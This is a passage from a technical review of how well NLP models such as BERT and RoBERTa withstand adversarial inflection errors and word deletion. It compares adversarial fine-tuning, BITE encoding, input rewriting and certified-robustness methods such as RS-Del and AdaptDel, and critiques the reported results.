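On answerable questions, an attack lowered the original SpanBERT's score by 19 points. After one extra epoch of training, a new attack lowered it by only 4 points, but the score on clean text fell by 1.7 points. The extra epoch covered five versions of every example, so it involved more training than one pass over the original data.

The counts in step 2 came from the same evaluation sets that Tan and colleagues used to measure the improvement. This is a flaw in the design, but probably a minor one, because the counts contain no sentences or answers. A comparison in the paper's appendix supports this. The old attack lowered the retrained model's score on answerable questions by 1.6 points with the counts, and by 1.4 points when every inflection had the same probability, which requires no counts. The main effect of the counts was that SpanBERT scored higher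 on answerable questions (86.80 against 84.52) but lower on the whole dataset (86.00 against 87.12), so it must have been worse at recognising questions without an answer. The appendix does not give scores under the new attack for the version without counts.

Translation scores rose by 11 BLEU under attack but fell by 3.3 on clean text, and the clean score was still down 2.6 after four epochs. This is probably because step 3 often changes the correct translation while the French reference stays the same. The model thus learns to treat English endings as unreliable, so it translates perturbed text better but clean text worse. Tan and colleagues also tried to save time by using only part of the training set, which made the drop on clean text much larger. The clean score fell to 36.59 with a quarter of the data and to 30.90 with a twentieth.

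Yin and colleagues used a more computationally intensive method, running their greedy search on the training examples for MRPC, the paraphrase task. They then retrained BERT on the original and corrupted pairs together. Adding a small number of corrupted pairs raised accuracy on a corrupted development set from 46% to 82%. Adding more raised it further and hardly changed accuracy on clean text. Only three of their eight error types are inflectional, and they do not report results by type.

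They also appear to have tested on one fixed corrupted set, which corresponds to the "old attack" column above. SpanBERT scored similarly on the old and new attacks, but the two scores can differ greatly. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT on synonym swaps in IMDB film reviews. The retrained model correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the original model, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 85% before the training. The 82% on MRPC could therefore greatly overestimate how well the retrained BERT would do against a new search.

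Adversarial fine-tuning has to be repeated for every dataset a model is trained on. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their method to curing a symptom instead of its cause.

### Encoding the ending separately

Their next paper, *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), changes how text is encoded for the model and leaves the training examples unchanged. Its method, Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), tags each word with its part of speech, then replaces every inflected noun, verb and adjective with its lemma followed by a symbol for the inflection. The ordinary subword tokenizer then processes the result.

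| Text | Encoded as |
|---|---|
| The dancers took a bow | The, dancer, PLURAL, take, PAST, a, bow |
| The dancers takes a bow | The, dancer, PLURAL, take, THIRD-PERSON, a, bow |

In BITE's encoding, a wrong ending changes the inflection symbol but not the lemma. Without BITE, *took* and *takes* are separate entries in BERT's list of subwords, and the network has to learn from examples that they belong to the same verb. BITE adds a symbol only to inflected words, which make up about 18% of the paper's sample text. The encoded text was generally less than 13% longer, because the tokenizer broke fewer words into pieces.

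The table compares BITE with adversarial fine-tuning. The matched MNLI set shares its genres with the training data, and the mismatched set does not. Tan and colleagues ran a separate MORPHEUS attack on each model. The scores are accuracy for MNLI and F1 on answerable questions for SQuAD 2.0.

| BERT version | Matched, clean | Matched, attacked | Mismatched, clean | Mismatched, attacked | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, attacked |
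|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.44 | 58.70 | 83.59 | 59.75 | 74.58 | 61.37 |
| BITE | 83.01 | 76.11 | 83.50 | 76.64 | 74.50 | 71.33 |
| Ordinary, adversarially fine-tuned | 83.86 | 83.87 | 83.86 | 75.77 | 79.07 | 72.21 |
| BITE, one more clean epoch | 82.21 | 81.05 | 83.36 | 81.04 | 75.46 | 72.56 |

With no additional data, BITE raised BERT's accuracy on the attacked matched set from 58.70% to 76.11%. BERT kept 86% of its above-chance accuracy under attack, up from 51%, while its accuracy on clean text fell by 0.4 points.

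Adversarial fine-tuning seems to do even better on the matched set, where the attack apparently has no effect, but on the mismatched set accuracy still drops by 8 points. Tan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning protects a model less well on unfamiliar genres, whereas BITE works equally well on both sets. This conclusion depends on a doubtful number, the matched accuracy under attack (83.87), which is higher than the clean accuracy (83.86). MORPHEUS stops as soon as the model is wrong and keeps only changes that raise the loss, so it should never improve a score. The clean score is also identical for the two sets, which suggests an error in copying the table. On the mismatched set alone, fine-tuning scores 75.77% under attack and BITE without extra training scores 76.64%, which is almost a tie.

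The last row shows that one more epoch on clean text improved BITE's accuracy under attack by about 5 points on each MNLI set. The paper has no such comparison for ordinary BERT, so some of the benefit of adversarial fine-tuning may come from longer training and not from the perturbed examples. Adversarial fine-tuning also raised the clean SQuAD score by 4.5 points, so the original model had probably not trained for long enough. Under attack, the fine-tuned model lost 9% of its clean score, and BITE with the extra epoch lost 4% of its own.

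BITE also relies on a part-of-speech tagger. In one MNLI sentence, "it could turns out even better", the tagger mistagged *turns* as a singular noun, so BITE did not split it. Taggers are trained on edited standard English, so they are likely to make more mistakes on the nonstandard sentences that BITE is meant to handle.

For English-to-German translation, BITE raised the BLEU score from 29.13 to 29.61 on clean text and from 14.71 to 17.77 under attack. Training also took 28% fewer steps. The attack still reduced the model's BLEU score by 40%, which is consistent with the earlier finding that many of these edits change the correct translation.

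### Which tasks need the endings

To test whether the inflection symbols were useful, Tan and colleagues replaced them all with a single dummy symbol and retrained the models.

| Task | BITE, clean | Dummy, clean | BITE, attacked | Dummy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 83.01 | 82.28 | 76.11 | 80.17 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 83.50 | 83.18 | 76.64 | 81.21 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 74.50 | 68.85 | 71.33 | 70.68 |
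| SQuAD 2.0, all | 72.71 | 72.90 | 69.23 | 69.29 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 29.61 | 28.14 | 17.77 | 20.91 |

On MNLI the dummy lowered the score by less than a point on clean text and raised it by 4 to 5 points under attack. BERT hardly needed the information about which ending a word had, and that information made it more vulnerable to attack. Translation lost 1.5 BLEU on clean text and fell below the ordinary tokenizer's score. That makes sense, because translating into German depends on the tense of the English verb.

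The evidence that question answering depends on inflections is weak. Tan and colleagues also count it among the tasks that need them, because the score on answerable questions fell by nearly 6 points, to 68.85. But the score on the whole dataset rose slightly, so the model must have gained about as much on unanswerable questions as it lost on answerable ones, possibly by responding "no answer" more often. The 68.85 is also suspect because the same model scored higher under attack (70.68).

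The dummy symbol appears only after inflected words, so *dancers* has it and *dancer* does not, and the model can still tell plural nouns from singular ones. But it can no longer tell *returns*, *returned* and *returning* apart. The MNLI result thus suggests that BERT could do without tense and most agreement on this dataset, but does not show that it could do without noun number. The attack could also still add or remove the dummy symbol by switching between a base form and an inflected one. This may partly explain why the attack still lowered the MNLI score by 2 points, though Tan and colleagues attribute that loss to errors by the tagger.

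### Correcting the text before the model reads it

A third option is to leave the model as it is and repair its input. Reviewers of the MORPHEUS paper suggested passing sentences through a grammar corrector first. Tan and colleagues agreed that this would probably help, but objected that the corrector is often another transformer and would double the computation for every query. An institution with little money might leave it out, which would harm the users who need it. Fine-tuning adds no computation after training.

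Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built ATINTER, a more general system of this kind. They trained T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, to undo the synonym swaps made by TextFooler. Since TextFooler changes a sentence one word at a time, they used every intermediate version as a training input and the original sentence as the target. They also paired unedited sentences with themselves so the rewriter would learn to leave clean text unchanged.

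On SST-2, the rewriter raised the share of TextFooler attacks that BERT withstood from 4.8% to 24.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%. On AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, the share rose from 18.2% to 73.0%. The rewriter can also protect models it was not trained for. The SST-2 version helped RoBERTa about as much as BERT and raised the news classifier's share to 30.8%. On MNLI it had almost no effect (1.1% to 2.8%). Each text took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for one of the retrained classifiers.

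Gupta and colleagues did not test wrong endings or deletions. Wrong endings should be easier to repair than synonym substitutions, because the lemma is still there and has only a few possible forms. Deleted words are probably harder to repair, since RoBERTa usually failed to supply the hidden noun in Talman and colleagues' MRPC test.

### Random deletion as extra training data

Researchers used word deletion in training before they used it to test robustness. In word dropout, a random set of words is removed from each text, with a new set chosen each time the network processes the text. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer et al., 2015) used this method on a network that averages the representations of all the words in a text. The purpose was to keep the network from depending on a few particular words.

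In *EDA: Easy Data Augmentation* (2019), Wei and Zou added edited copies of the training texts, using four kinds of edit: random deletion, synonym replacement, random insertion and swapping two words. Each copy kept its original label. On five classification tasks with older networks, the four edits together improved accuracy by an average of 0.8 points with the full training sets and 3 points with only 500 examples. Deletion helped at low rates but greatly reduced accuracy when it removed up to half of the words, presumably because many of the texts no longer matched their labels.

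The benefit largely disappears for pre-trained transformers. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020), Longpre, Wang and DuBois tested EDA on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and found no consistent improvement, even with little training data. One plausible explanation is that models such as BERT are already trained on incomplete text, since they are pre-trained to fill in missing words.

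More careful edits have sometimes done better. Li, Cohn and Baldwin, in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity* (2017), added reordered sentences and sentences with substituted words to sentiment datasets, and Yin and colleagues report that this improved performance. Mayer, Marro and colleagues, in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Topic-Dependent Argument Classification*, trained BERT to recognise arguments for and against a given position. They used eight edits. These included deleting punctuation and adding adverbs, but not deleting words or changing their endings. F1 on unedited text rose from 73.7 to 80.2 for topics in the training data. For new topics, it fell from 60.9 to 59.3 on one dataset and rose by one point on another. The edits made the training set about twenty times larger, so some of the gain may come from additional training steps.

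### Training without a whole word class

Talman and colleagues removed every word of one part of speech from MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, again without changing the labels. The following table shows BERT's accuracy when that part of speech was missing from the training data, the test data or both.

| Words removed | Missing in training only | Missing in test only | Missing in both |
|---|---|---|---|
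| None | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Determiners | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Adjectives | 81.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Verbs | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Nouns | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Adverbs | 80.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| All but nouns and verbs | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

A model fine-tuned on MNLI with all nouns deleted lost only 3.02 points on intact text. Deleting all adverbs instead caused a slightly larger loss, 3.53 points, even though the training set has 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. The adverbs probably mattered more because they include MNLI's negation cues.

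Talman and colleagues were surprised by how small the losses were and saw them mainly as a sign that the data contain shortcuts. The table also supports a more favourable reading. The model trained without nouns scored 80.7% on intact text and 73.4% on text without nouns, so it made good use of nouns when they were present. It can't have learned their meanings from the fine-tuning data, so it must have learned them in pre-training, which Talman and colleagues also mention as a possible contributor. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model how to do the task, which it could then do with words missing from the fine-tuning examples.

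The last two columns show how training on damaged text affects accuracy on text damaged in the same way. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.4% on pairs without nouns, and from 52.9% to 61.3% on pairs reduced to nouns and verbs. The model has become more robust on pairs where a careful reader could still work out the answer, but on the rest it has only become better at guessing the label from the remaining words.

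Removing nouns from the training data lowered accuracy more on ANLI than on MNLI. When RoBERTa-large was trained without nouns on ANLI and three other inference datasets, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 57.6% on round 1 of ANLI, from 48.9% to 40.3% on round 2 and from 44.4% to 41.0% on round 3. On round 1 it kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 94% for BERT on MNLI. The two tests used different models and training data, but removing nouns from the test data also lowered accuracy more on ANLI than on MNLI.

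Finally, Talman and colleagues combined the intact training set with eight copies, each lacking one word class. BERT's accuracy on intact text rose from 83.74% to 84.09% on the matched set and from 83.76% to 84.30% on the mismatched set. They suggest that the missing words act as regularisation, making it harder for the model to fit accidental features of the training data. The matched-set gain of 0.35 points is within the range expected from chance differences between training runs. The combined set is also nine times as large as the original. Talman and colleagues did not report how this model performed on damaged text, so it is unknown whether the mixture made it more robust to deletion.

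### Training for low confidence on remnants

Keeping the original label makes little sense when the remaining text no longer supports it. Feng and colleagues addressed this problem directly. They ran input reduction on all the training examples to collect remnants on which the model was still confident, then fine-tuned the model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over the intact examples x and rewards a high probability for the correct answer y. The second runs over the remnants x̃ and rewards high entropy H, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With three labels, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.11, and equal probabilities have the maximum entropy of 1.10. The weight λ was 0.001 for the two text tasks. Training alternated between two batches of intact examples and two batches of remnants.

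After this training, the researchers ran input reduction again and asked people to answer the new remnants.

| Task | Accuracy, before and after | Words left, before and after | People on the remnants, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4, 78.0 | 2.3, 5.0 | 32, 52 |
| SNLI, entailment | 85.7, 85.7 (all labels) | 1.5, 2.2 (all labels) | 28, 32 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 53, 51 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 61, 64 |
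| VQA | 61.6, 61.5 | 2.3, 2.9 | 41, 52 |

The training barely reduced performance on intact examples, and the models needed more of the question to keep their answer. For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the original model kept its answer with 91% confidence when only *did* was left. After the training, the shortest remnant that preserved the answer was "spend Astor money on?", and confidence had fallen to 52%. The improvement on SNLI was much smaller. The models still kept their answer with only two words left on average, and people still could not recognise entailment from those words.

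Feng and colleagues repeated the training with words deleted at random, down to the same lengths. This neither lengthened the remnants nor increased the number of correct answers, although random edits had worked well for inflections. Input reduction keeps the few words that trigger the confident answer, but random deletion probably removes them, so the model has nothing to unlearn.

Input reduction produced both the training data and the evaluation data, so the test has the same weakness as a fixed set of adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues did not check whether the models also became less confident after other deletions, and their models were not transformers. Longpre, Lu and DuBois later penalised overconfidence on such reduced inputs in question answering, and found that this improved neither generalisation nor robustness to adversarial examples. Welbl and colleagues had more success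 when they labelled questions with substituted words as unanswerable and added them to the training data. The resulting models were less undersensitive on new questions.

### Whether robustness to one edit carries over to others

None of these studies trained a model on wrong endings and then tested it on deletions, or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from attacks that replace words. Yoo and Qi built a fast synonym attack called A2T. Before each of three training epochs, they ran it on the training data until the adversarial examples amounted to 20% of the dataset. A larger share did not make the model more robust. The table shows the success rates (%) of five attacks on BERT before and after this training. MR is a set of short film reviews and Yelp a set of business reviews.

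| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9, 12.7 | 20.9, 13.2 | 25.4, 11.5 | 53.3, 15.6 |
| PSO | 43.8, 16.5 | 81.6, 73.2 | 40.3, 26.4 | 92.1, 89.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0, 66.0 | 91.6, 90.6 | 55.9, 57.9 | 97.5, 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5, 46.7 | 52.6, 51.5 | 37.8, 34.4 | 76.7, 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5, 70.9 | 82.1, 80.4 | 67.9, 65.4 | 98.5, 97.5 |

Some robustness carried over to the other attacks, most clearly on IMDB's long reviews. On SNLI, the training cut A2T's success rate by 71% but the other attacks' rates by only 1 to 5%, although all five attacks substitute words. The other attacks have looser rules than A2T about what counts as an acceptable edit, so some of their remaining successes may come from edits that changed the meaning.

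Yoo and Qi also tried a version in which BERT suggested the replacements. These fit the context but often change the meaning, so many of the training examples had the wrong label. Training on them lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points, while training with A2T's synonyms raised it slightly on three. Automatically deleting words from training data carries the same risk, because no annotators discard the unusable sentences.

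Training on one kind of edit can make a model more vulnerable to another. Gupta and colleagues compared an adversarially trained BERT with their rewriter, which tries to restore perturbed text. On SST-2, the adversarially trained model withstood only 10.1% of attacks that misspell words, compared with 18.6% for the original BERT. Its accuracy on clean text was also 4 points lower, and it withstood TextFooler hardly better than the original did. The rewriter was trained only on synonym swaps, but it raised the share of misspelling attacks that BERT withstood to 25.3%. Restoring ordinary text may generalise better than training a classifier to tolerate a particular kind of damage, at least when enough of the original text remains to restore it.

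For large language models, the relevant training is usually instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) removed stopwords from instructions or shuffled their words, and found that training on the altered instructions sometimes improved scores on MMLU, GSM8K and other benchmarks. This is the closest counterpart to training on ablated data, but it does not involve wrong endings. It is still unclear whether these models need adversarial fine-tuning on inflections or would benefit from it, since their pre-training data probably contain much unedited writing by learners and dialect speakers. Users of commercial models often cannot retrain them or change their tokenizers, so rewriting the input is the only one of the three defences they can use. Larger rewriters worked better in Gupta and colleagues' tests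 on SST-2, where BERT withstood an average of 22% of attacks with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 46% with one of 3 billion.

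## Proofs about what deletion can and cannot change

There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to delete ten words from a 200-word review, too many for an attack to try. A certificate is a proof that covers all of them, and the most widely applicable way to obtain one is to delete words at random before classifying the text.

### A vote over shortened copies

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method, randomised deletion, for classifiers of any kind of sequence, including computer code as well as text. It has three steps:

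1. Make many copies of the text and drop each word from each copy with probability p, independently of the other words.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy.
3. Take the most common answer as the answer for the whole text.

Suppose copies of a review are made by deleting each word independently with probability p, and a classifier labels a share μ of all possible copies "positive". An attacker then deletes r words from the review. A copy of the original lacks all r of those words with probability p^r. Each of the other words is still deleted with probability p, so these copies follow the same distribution as copies of the attacked review.

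Let μ′ be the positive share for the attacked review. The other copies of the original, a share of 1 − p^r, contain at least one of the r words. At most, all of them voted "positive", so

μ ≤ p^r μ′ + (1 − p^r), and therefore μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r

"Positive" keeps its majority if μ′ is above one half, which is certain when

μ > 1 − p^r/2

With p = 0.9, the vote share must exceed 0.55 to guarantee the answer against one deletion, 0.705 against five and 0.826 against ten. With p = 0.5, it must exceed 0.984 to guarantee the answer against five. A high deletion rate helps because most copies already lack the words that the attacker removes. The proof holds for any classifier in step 2, including a transformer of any size.

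*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for any mixture of deletions, replacements and insertions, and shows that it matches the theorem in *RS-Del* except for a rounding term, typically below 10⁻⁷. For deletions alone, the bound reduces to the formula above.

The bound also covers wrong endings, which count as replacements. Copies that lack all r replaced words are the same whichever version of the text they come from, but the votes from all the other copies might change. The answer is therefore safe only if μ > 3/2 − p^r. For insertions, the condition is μ > 1/(2p^r). The table gives the required vote shares for p = 0.9.

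| Words changed | Deleted | Replaced, for example by a wrong ending | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 77.1% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| 6 | 73.4% | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | Impossible | Impossible |

At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction against seven wrong endings, because more than half of the copies still contain at least one of the seven words.

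### Sampling error

A 200-word text has 2²⁰⁰ possible shortened copies, so Huang and colleagues estimate the vote share from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 4,000 more to certify it. To allow for sampling error, they replace the observed share with a lower confidence limit. If the model labels 2,240 of the 4,000 copies "positive", the observed share is 56%, but the limit is just under 55%, which is too low to certify even one deletion at p = 0.9. A unanimous vote shows only that the true share is very probably above 99.9%, which is enough to certify about 60 deletions.

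The guarantee is statistical because it relies on sampling. At the 95% confidence level used, the procedure has up to a 5% chance of falsely certifying a given text. Certifying a text with RoBERTa took about two to four seconds, but the same procedure would need 5,000 calls to a large language model for a single answer.

### Results for Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certified classifiers separately against synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion. For deletion, the program blanks out each word with probability p and shuffles the whole text. The researchers tested an LSTM and BERT on 500 texts from each of three datasets, using 100,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 99.9%. Certified accuracy is the percentage of texts that a model classifies correctly and can certify.

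| Dataset (average words) | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43) | LSTM | 91.8 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| | BERT | 93.7 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Amazon reviews (81) | LSTM | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| | BERT | 94.4 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| IMDB reviews (215) | LSTM | 86.2 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| | BERT | 91.5 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 89.2 |

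These percentages make the protection look stronger than it is, because they set no minimum for the certificate's radius, the number of deletions it covers. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows and eventually drops to zero. The paper's example of a deletion radius is two words.

The small radii are partly due to the theorem. For texts of ordinary length, its condition for certifying δ deletions from n words amounts to

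C(n, δ) ≤ p_A/p_B

where C(n, δ) is the number of ways to choose δ words from n, and p_A and p_B are the estimated vote shares of the leading answer and its closest rival. For a 43-word news item, the leading answer needs 43 times as many votes as its rival to certify one deletion, and 903 times as many to certify two. If the rival gets all the other votes, that means shares of 97.7% and 99.9%. The p^r argument requires only 65% and 75.5% at p = 0.7. It applies to this classifier too, provided the program doesn't cut the text off at a maximum length, because shuffling removes any effect of the gaps' positions. The reported radii therefore probably understate how many deletions the classifier can withstand.

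Text-CRS limits how far words move and how much their numerical representations change. Huang and colleagues raise another objection, that such certificates typically fail to cover arbitrary word edits in any number. This is a serious problem for insertions but less so for deletions, because complete shuffling makes word positions irrelevant.

### Longer texts can lose more words

A 400-word review can lose 95% of its words and still contain 20, while a 40-word review would be left with two. AdaptDel therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text:

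p(n) = max(0.9, 1 − k/n)

Here n is the number of words and k is about a tenth of the average length in the dataset, or 23 words for IMDB. A 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 460-word review loses 95%, so both keep 23 on average.

This complicates the proof, because deleting words from a long text also changes its deletion rate. Copies of the original that happen to lack those words no longer follow the same distribution as copies of the attacked text. Huang and colleagues correct for the difference and then assume the least favourable classifier consistent with the observed votes. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to find the best number of words to keep in each group.

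They tested both methods with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on shortened texts, and compared them with a fixed rate of 90%. LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news, and SpamAssassin is a collection of emails. Each cell for the three deletion methods gives the accuracy in per cent, then the mean radius in words. The radius covers any mixture of deletions, replacements and insertions, and is zero for misclassified texts. Two dataset labels in the paper's main results table conflict with its other results, and the rows here follow those other results.

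| Dataset (average words) | Ordinary RoBERTa | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings (134) | 69.3 | 58.6, 0.75 | 57.0, 0.99 | 56.2, 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5 | 88.3, 2.35 | 88.0, 2.86 | 88.1, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0 | 97.8, 5.03 | 97.7, 6.25 | 96.9, 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2 | 98.2, 4.94 | 97.9, 5.65 | 95.1, 10.69 |

With a fixed deletion rate of 90%, no certificate against arbitrary edits can exceed six words, and the averages for emails and news were already close to that limit. AdaptDel+ more than doubled those averages, but it improved the radius by only 3% for Yelp and 18% for IMDB. The paper's headline result is that a typical certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts covered by about ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

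The next table shows how accuracy and radius depend on AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate.

| Minimum rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9, 0.16 | 94.6, 0.34 | 98.2, 0.53 |
| 80% | 63.1, 0.61 | 90.6, 1.61 | 98.0, 3.20 |
| 90% | 57.0, 0.99 | 88.0, 2.86 | 97.7, 6.25 |
| 95% | 48.4, 1.41 | 85.3, 4.26 | 97.7, 11.58 |

Spam remains easy to recognise from a twentieth of an email, presumably because many of its words are suspicious. Telling a four-star review from a five-star one requires finer distinctions, and accuracy on Yelp falls by almost 20 points between the lowest and highest deletion rates.

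A radius of about three words in a 231-word review is small compared with the 15% of words that Yin and colleagues' attacks could change. But the classifier often withstands larger changes than its certificate guarantees. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler lowered AdaptDel's accuracy from 86% to 48.5%, and an adversarially trained model's from 94% to 10%.

### Certificates for wrong endings

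Randomised deletion treats changing *returned* to *return* like replacing *returned* with any other word. Limiting the number of changed characters matches wrong endings more closely. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It is one for *team* and *teams*, two for *returned* and *return*, and three for *return* and *returning*.

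In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated a limit G on how much a single character edit can change the difference between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by g, the answer cannot change for at least g/G edits, rounded down. For example, if g = 2.5 and G = 1, two character edits cannot change the answer. This certificate requires only one run of the model and no sampling.

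They used small convolutional networks that read individual characters. For each network, the table gives percentages for the version with the best certified accuracy at two edits. The third column comes from trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 for one AG News text.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Correct after every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
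| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 6.8 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The method fails to certify many safe texts, because G describes the worst edit to any text. Training the network to keep G small also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, the same kind of network reached 86 to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but none of its answers could be certified. The method doesn't yet work for transformers, because their tokenizers regroup characters after an edit and their outputs have no general limit of this kind.

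A certificate for word replacement could fit inflections better. In the established method, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe, each word has a short list of permitted synonyms. A program finds the lowest and highest values in each position of the listed words' numerical representations. It then calculates, layer by layer, how far the network's scores can vary within those limits. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, no combination of permitted replacements can change the answer.

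The words in this calculation don't have to be synonyms, so a list could contain *return*, *returns*, *returned* and *returning* instead. The calculation would then cover every combination of endings at once, including those that MORPHEUS misses because it changes one word at a time. The lists would also be short, which keeps the limits narrow. However, the limits widen with each layer, so the method works best for small networks with special training. None of the studies discussed here applied it to inflections.

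A model that can do without endings can have an even simpler guarantee. If a fixed table replaces every word with its lemma before the text reaches the model, re-inflection cannot change the model's input. The table must not depend on a part-of-speech tagger, which can make errors when an ending is wrong, so it has to merge ambiguous forms such as *left* and *leave*. The model also loses tense and number. This loss might matter little on MNLI, where BERT lost less than a point when Tan and colleagues replaced all its inflection symbols with a single dummy.

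### When *not* is one of the deleted words

A certificate that no single deletion will change a classifier's label also covers the deletion of *not*. If a classifier correctly labels "The sequel does not disappoint the fans of the book" as positive and has such a certificate for that sentence, it must also label "The sequel does disappoint the fans of the book" as positive. The proof is valid, but it rules out oversensitivity by requiring undersensitivity, which guarantees a wrong label for the second sentence.

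With p = 0.9, deleting one word can change the vote share by at most ten percentage points. Deleting *not* can therefore reverse a positive answer only if its share was no higher than 55%. *Not* and *disappoint* appear together in only 1% of the copies. A copy of this ten-word sentence contains one word on average, and 35% of the copies are empty. The classifier therefore has almost no information about how the words relate to each other and has to rely on isolated cues.

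Deleting one *not* matters less in a long review, where it seldom changes the overall verdict. The deletion certificates described above all come from classifying reviews, news or emails. In natural language inference, a single word often determines the label, so a certificate that covers its deletion would be undesirable. Large radii can also be absurd for short texts. A unanimous vote on a 50-word text at p = 0.9 would certify the answer even after all 50 words were deleted.

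One remedy is to protect words such as *not* and *never*. If the random copies always keep them and the certificate covers only deletions of other words, the p^r proof works as before. This makes the guarantee narrower but more sensible. Character certificates can also guarantee a wrong answer, since changing one letter turns "the film is now funny" into "the film is not funny".

Tests on attacked texts have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues collected texts from which an attack had deleted words until an ordinary model failed. Their deletion-trained classifiers gave the original label, with a certificate, for 68 to 83% of these texts. But when they asked GPT-3.5 whether such texts still meant roughly the same as the originals, it answered yes for only 73 to 78%. Some of the certified labels may therefore be wrong for the shortened texts.

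### Proving that confidence does not rise

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, verified a property that guards against undersensitivity instead. They required that a model never become more confident in its answer when words are missing:

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every shortened version x′ of x

Here ŷ is the model's answer to the full text x. The rule allows the answer to change when *not* is deleted, or to stay the same if the model's confidence in it does not rise. In one of their examples, the premise was "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis was "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some of the premise's words raised the model's confidence in "entailment" from 86.4% to 91.9%.

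Such violations were common in the model they studied, a small predecessor of transformers called the decomposable attention model. For 20% of SNLI's test pairs, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise's words without lowering the model's confidence.

To prove that a pair has no violation, Welbl and colleagues used the fact that attention takes weighted averages of the words' representations. Deleting words changes the weights, but each result is still an average of the remaining words' representations, which limits the values that any set of deletions can produce. The program carries these limits through the later layers to calculate the highest possible confidence in the original answer. If that confidence is no higher than the model's confidence on the full text, the pair has no violation.

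With standard training, they could verify 2.8% of SNLI's test pairs. Training the model to keep the calculated limits narrow raised this to 18.4%. The remaining pairs don't all violate the rule, because the limits are often wider than the values that real deletions produce.

The authors chose a cautious rule because people disagree about how much confidence should fall when a particular word is deleted. They consider exceptions, such as deleting *somewhat*, rare in their datasets. Shortening a hypothesis is a more common exception. "A boy holds a toy" is less specific than "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", so a model may reasonably be more confident that the premise entails it. In sentiment analysis, deleting *slow* from an otherwise favourable review should also make a model more confident that the review is positive. The rule is therefore better suited to deletions from a premise, which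 usually remove evidence.

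## Text from learners and dialect speakers

Many of the learners and dialect speakers whom Tan and colleagues had in mind when they built MORPHEUS do leave endings unmarked or omit small words, as in these simple examples:

| Feature | Example | Standard English | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third-person *-s* | He speak English | He speaks English | African American, Singapore and learner English |
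| Unmarked plural | two ticket | two tickets | Singapore and learner English |
| No form of *be* | She always studying | She is always studying | African American, Singapore and learner English |
| No article | He bought new phone | He bought a new phone | Singapore, Indian and learner English |

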